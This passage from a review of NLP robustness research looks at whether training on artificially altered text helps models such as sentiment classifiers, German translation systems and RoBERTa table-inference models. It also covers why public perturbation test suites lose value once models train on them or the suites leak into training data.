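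The corrected rates are also uncertain because they come from samples of 100 items per task and rely on GPT-4 to judge whether the labels still held, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary inference items, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it on real misspelt text, so it is unclear how often it would block users who make typing errors.

### Does training on altered texts help?

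Gui and colleagues retrained ten aspect-based sentiment analysis models on texts altered by TextFlint. Average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 45.0% under RevTgt, which reverses the opinion on the target aspect, and from 65.1% to 74.2% under AddDiff, which adds a new aspect. The paper also reports a rise from 68.2% to 73.0% under RevNon, which reverses the opinions on other aspects, but the ten individual scores after retraining average 66.2%, so accuracy fell.

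Even the genuine rises are partly misleading. MGAN improved the most under RevTgt, from 15.0% to 76.3%, but fell to 14.1% under RevNon and 16.8% under AddDiff. A program that always answers "negative" would get these scores. BERT-base was one of four models that got worse under RevTgt, and its new scores fit a program that always answers "positive". Only two models, BERT+aspect and LCF-BERT, improved on all three tests.

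Gui and colleagues report no results for the retrained models on the original reviews or on other kinds of alteration. Belinkov and Bisk made that kind of comparison. The table shows how one German translation system, charCNN, scored after training on different texts.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
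| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| A mixture of all three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on keyboard errors left the system almost unaffected by them but did not help with real errors. Training on real errors helped with those, but it lowered the system's score on clean text by nine points. The improvement may be overstated, because the German list covered only 1,344 words and supplied both the training and the test errors. The system had probably already seen many of the test misspellings.

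Karpukhin and colleagues got better results by choosing the artificial errors differently. In their training text, 60% of the words were clean, and each of four errors (a deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letter) appeared in 10%. Training on this text raised the German model's score at the highest rate of real errors from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering about half the loss, and lowered its score on clean text by only 0.7 points. Without the deletions, the score at the highest error rate was 15.0. That fits the errors Belinkov and Bisk examined, a third of which were missing letters.

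The benefit did not extend to social media. On Reddit posts, the same training changed scores by only half a point, up in one translation direction and down in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that such posts differ from edited text mainly in vocabulary, grammar, emoji and deliberate abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique". They call the result preliminary. More recently, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* reported that training on artificial alterations did help BERT-like models with real Wikipedia edits.

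In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, a separate team (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer between five kinds of alteration. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a table of facts. They took a RoBERTa model already trained for this task, trained it further on 500 altered statements of one kind, and tested it on all five kinds. The last row is for a model trained on 500 of each kind.

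| Further training | Typing errors | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrase | Original test | New-domain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 62.3 |
| Typing errors | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Negation | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| Numbers | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 52.5 |
| Locations | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 49.7 |
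| Paraphrase | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 73.6 | 60.4 |
| All five | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 72.6 | 59.2 |

Training the model on one kind of alteration lowered its score on another kind in 12 of 20 cases. Training on altered numbers considerably raised the score on altered locations, and vice versa, perhaps because both alterations often turn a true statement into a contradiction. The model could score higher on both by answering "contradiction" more often, which would also explain why its accuracy on the original statements fell by 11 to 17 points.

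Mixed training raised the average score on the five altered sets by 8.5 points and left the original score almost unchanged, but the score on new domains fell by 3.1 points. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues report that mixed training also helped with swapped words, which the model had not trained on, but that test had only about 100 items.

They also tried adding instructions and worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt instead of retraining it. They conclude that explaining one kind of alteration prepares the model for others, but their figures give this only limited support. With ordinary worked examples, GPT-3.5 averaged 64.2% on the altered statements. Explaining typing errors and giving examples of them raised this to 67.1%, but the prompts for the other four kinds of alteration lowered it to between 61.2% and 63.2%.

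### Why a public suite loses its value

A test of keyboard errors is useful when it measures a wider ability, such as reading misspelt words. Once a model has trained on that kind of error, its score may reflect only what it learned about the rule that generates them. For example, before its extra training, the German system scored low on both keyboard errors and real errors because of the same weakness. Afterwards, the keyboard test no longer showed any weakness, but the score on real errors had not changed.

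Running the transformation with a new random seed does not solve this, because the new texts follow the same rule. Developers can also train on the suite by accident. Zhang and colleagues warn that robustness tests, like other public tests, can leak into a language model's training data. TextFlint's altered test sets have been available for download since 2021, so the training data of later models may include those exact texts.

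### Finding faults without predicting how often they occur

A developer can use a test suite to find faults without claiming that its results predict a failure rate, as the Microsoft team did with CheckList. A single valid example can show that a fault exists, even if the fault is rare in practice.

To work out what the fault costs, the team also needs to know how often it matters:

loss of accuracy in use = share of real inputs with the feature × drop on those inputs

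Suppose a sentiment model's accuracy drops by 30 points on reviews that praise one thing and criticise another. This lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points if 2% of a company's reviews are like this, and by 12 points if 40% are. A test suite can estimate the 30-point drop if its altered reviews resemble real ones, but the company needs its own data to find out how common such reviews are.

The defence is strongest for a team that can inspect the failures, compare them with its users' texts and decide which to repair. It is weaker for a buyer who sees only a table of scores, because the table does not show which failures would occur in the buyer's work. It is also weak when a suite finds no failures, since users may make errors that none of the suite's transformations produce.
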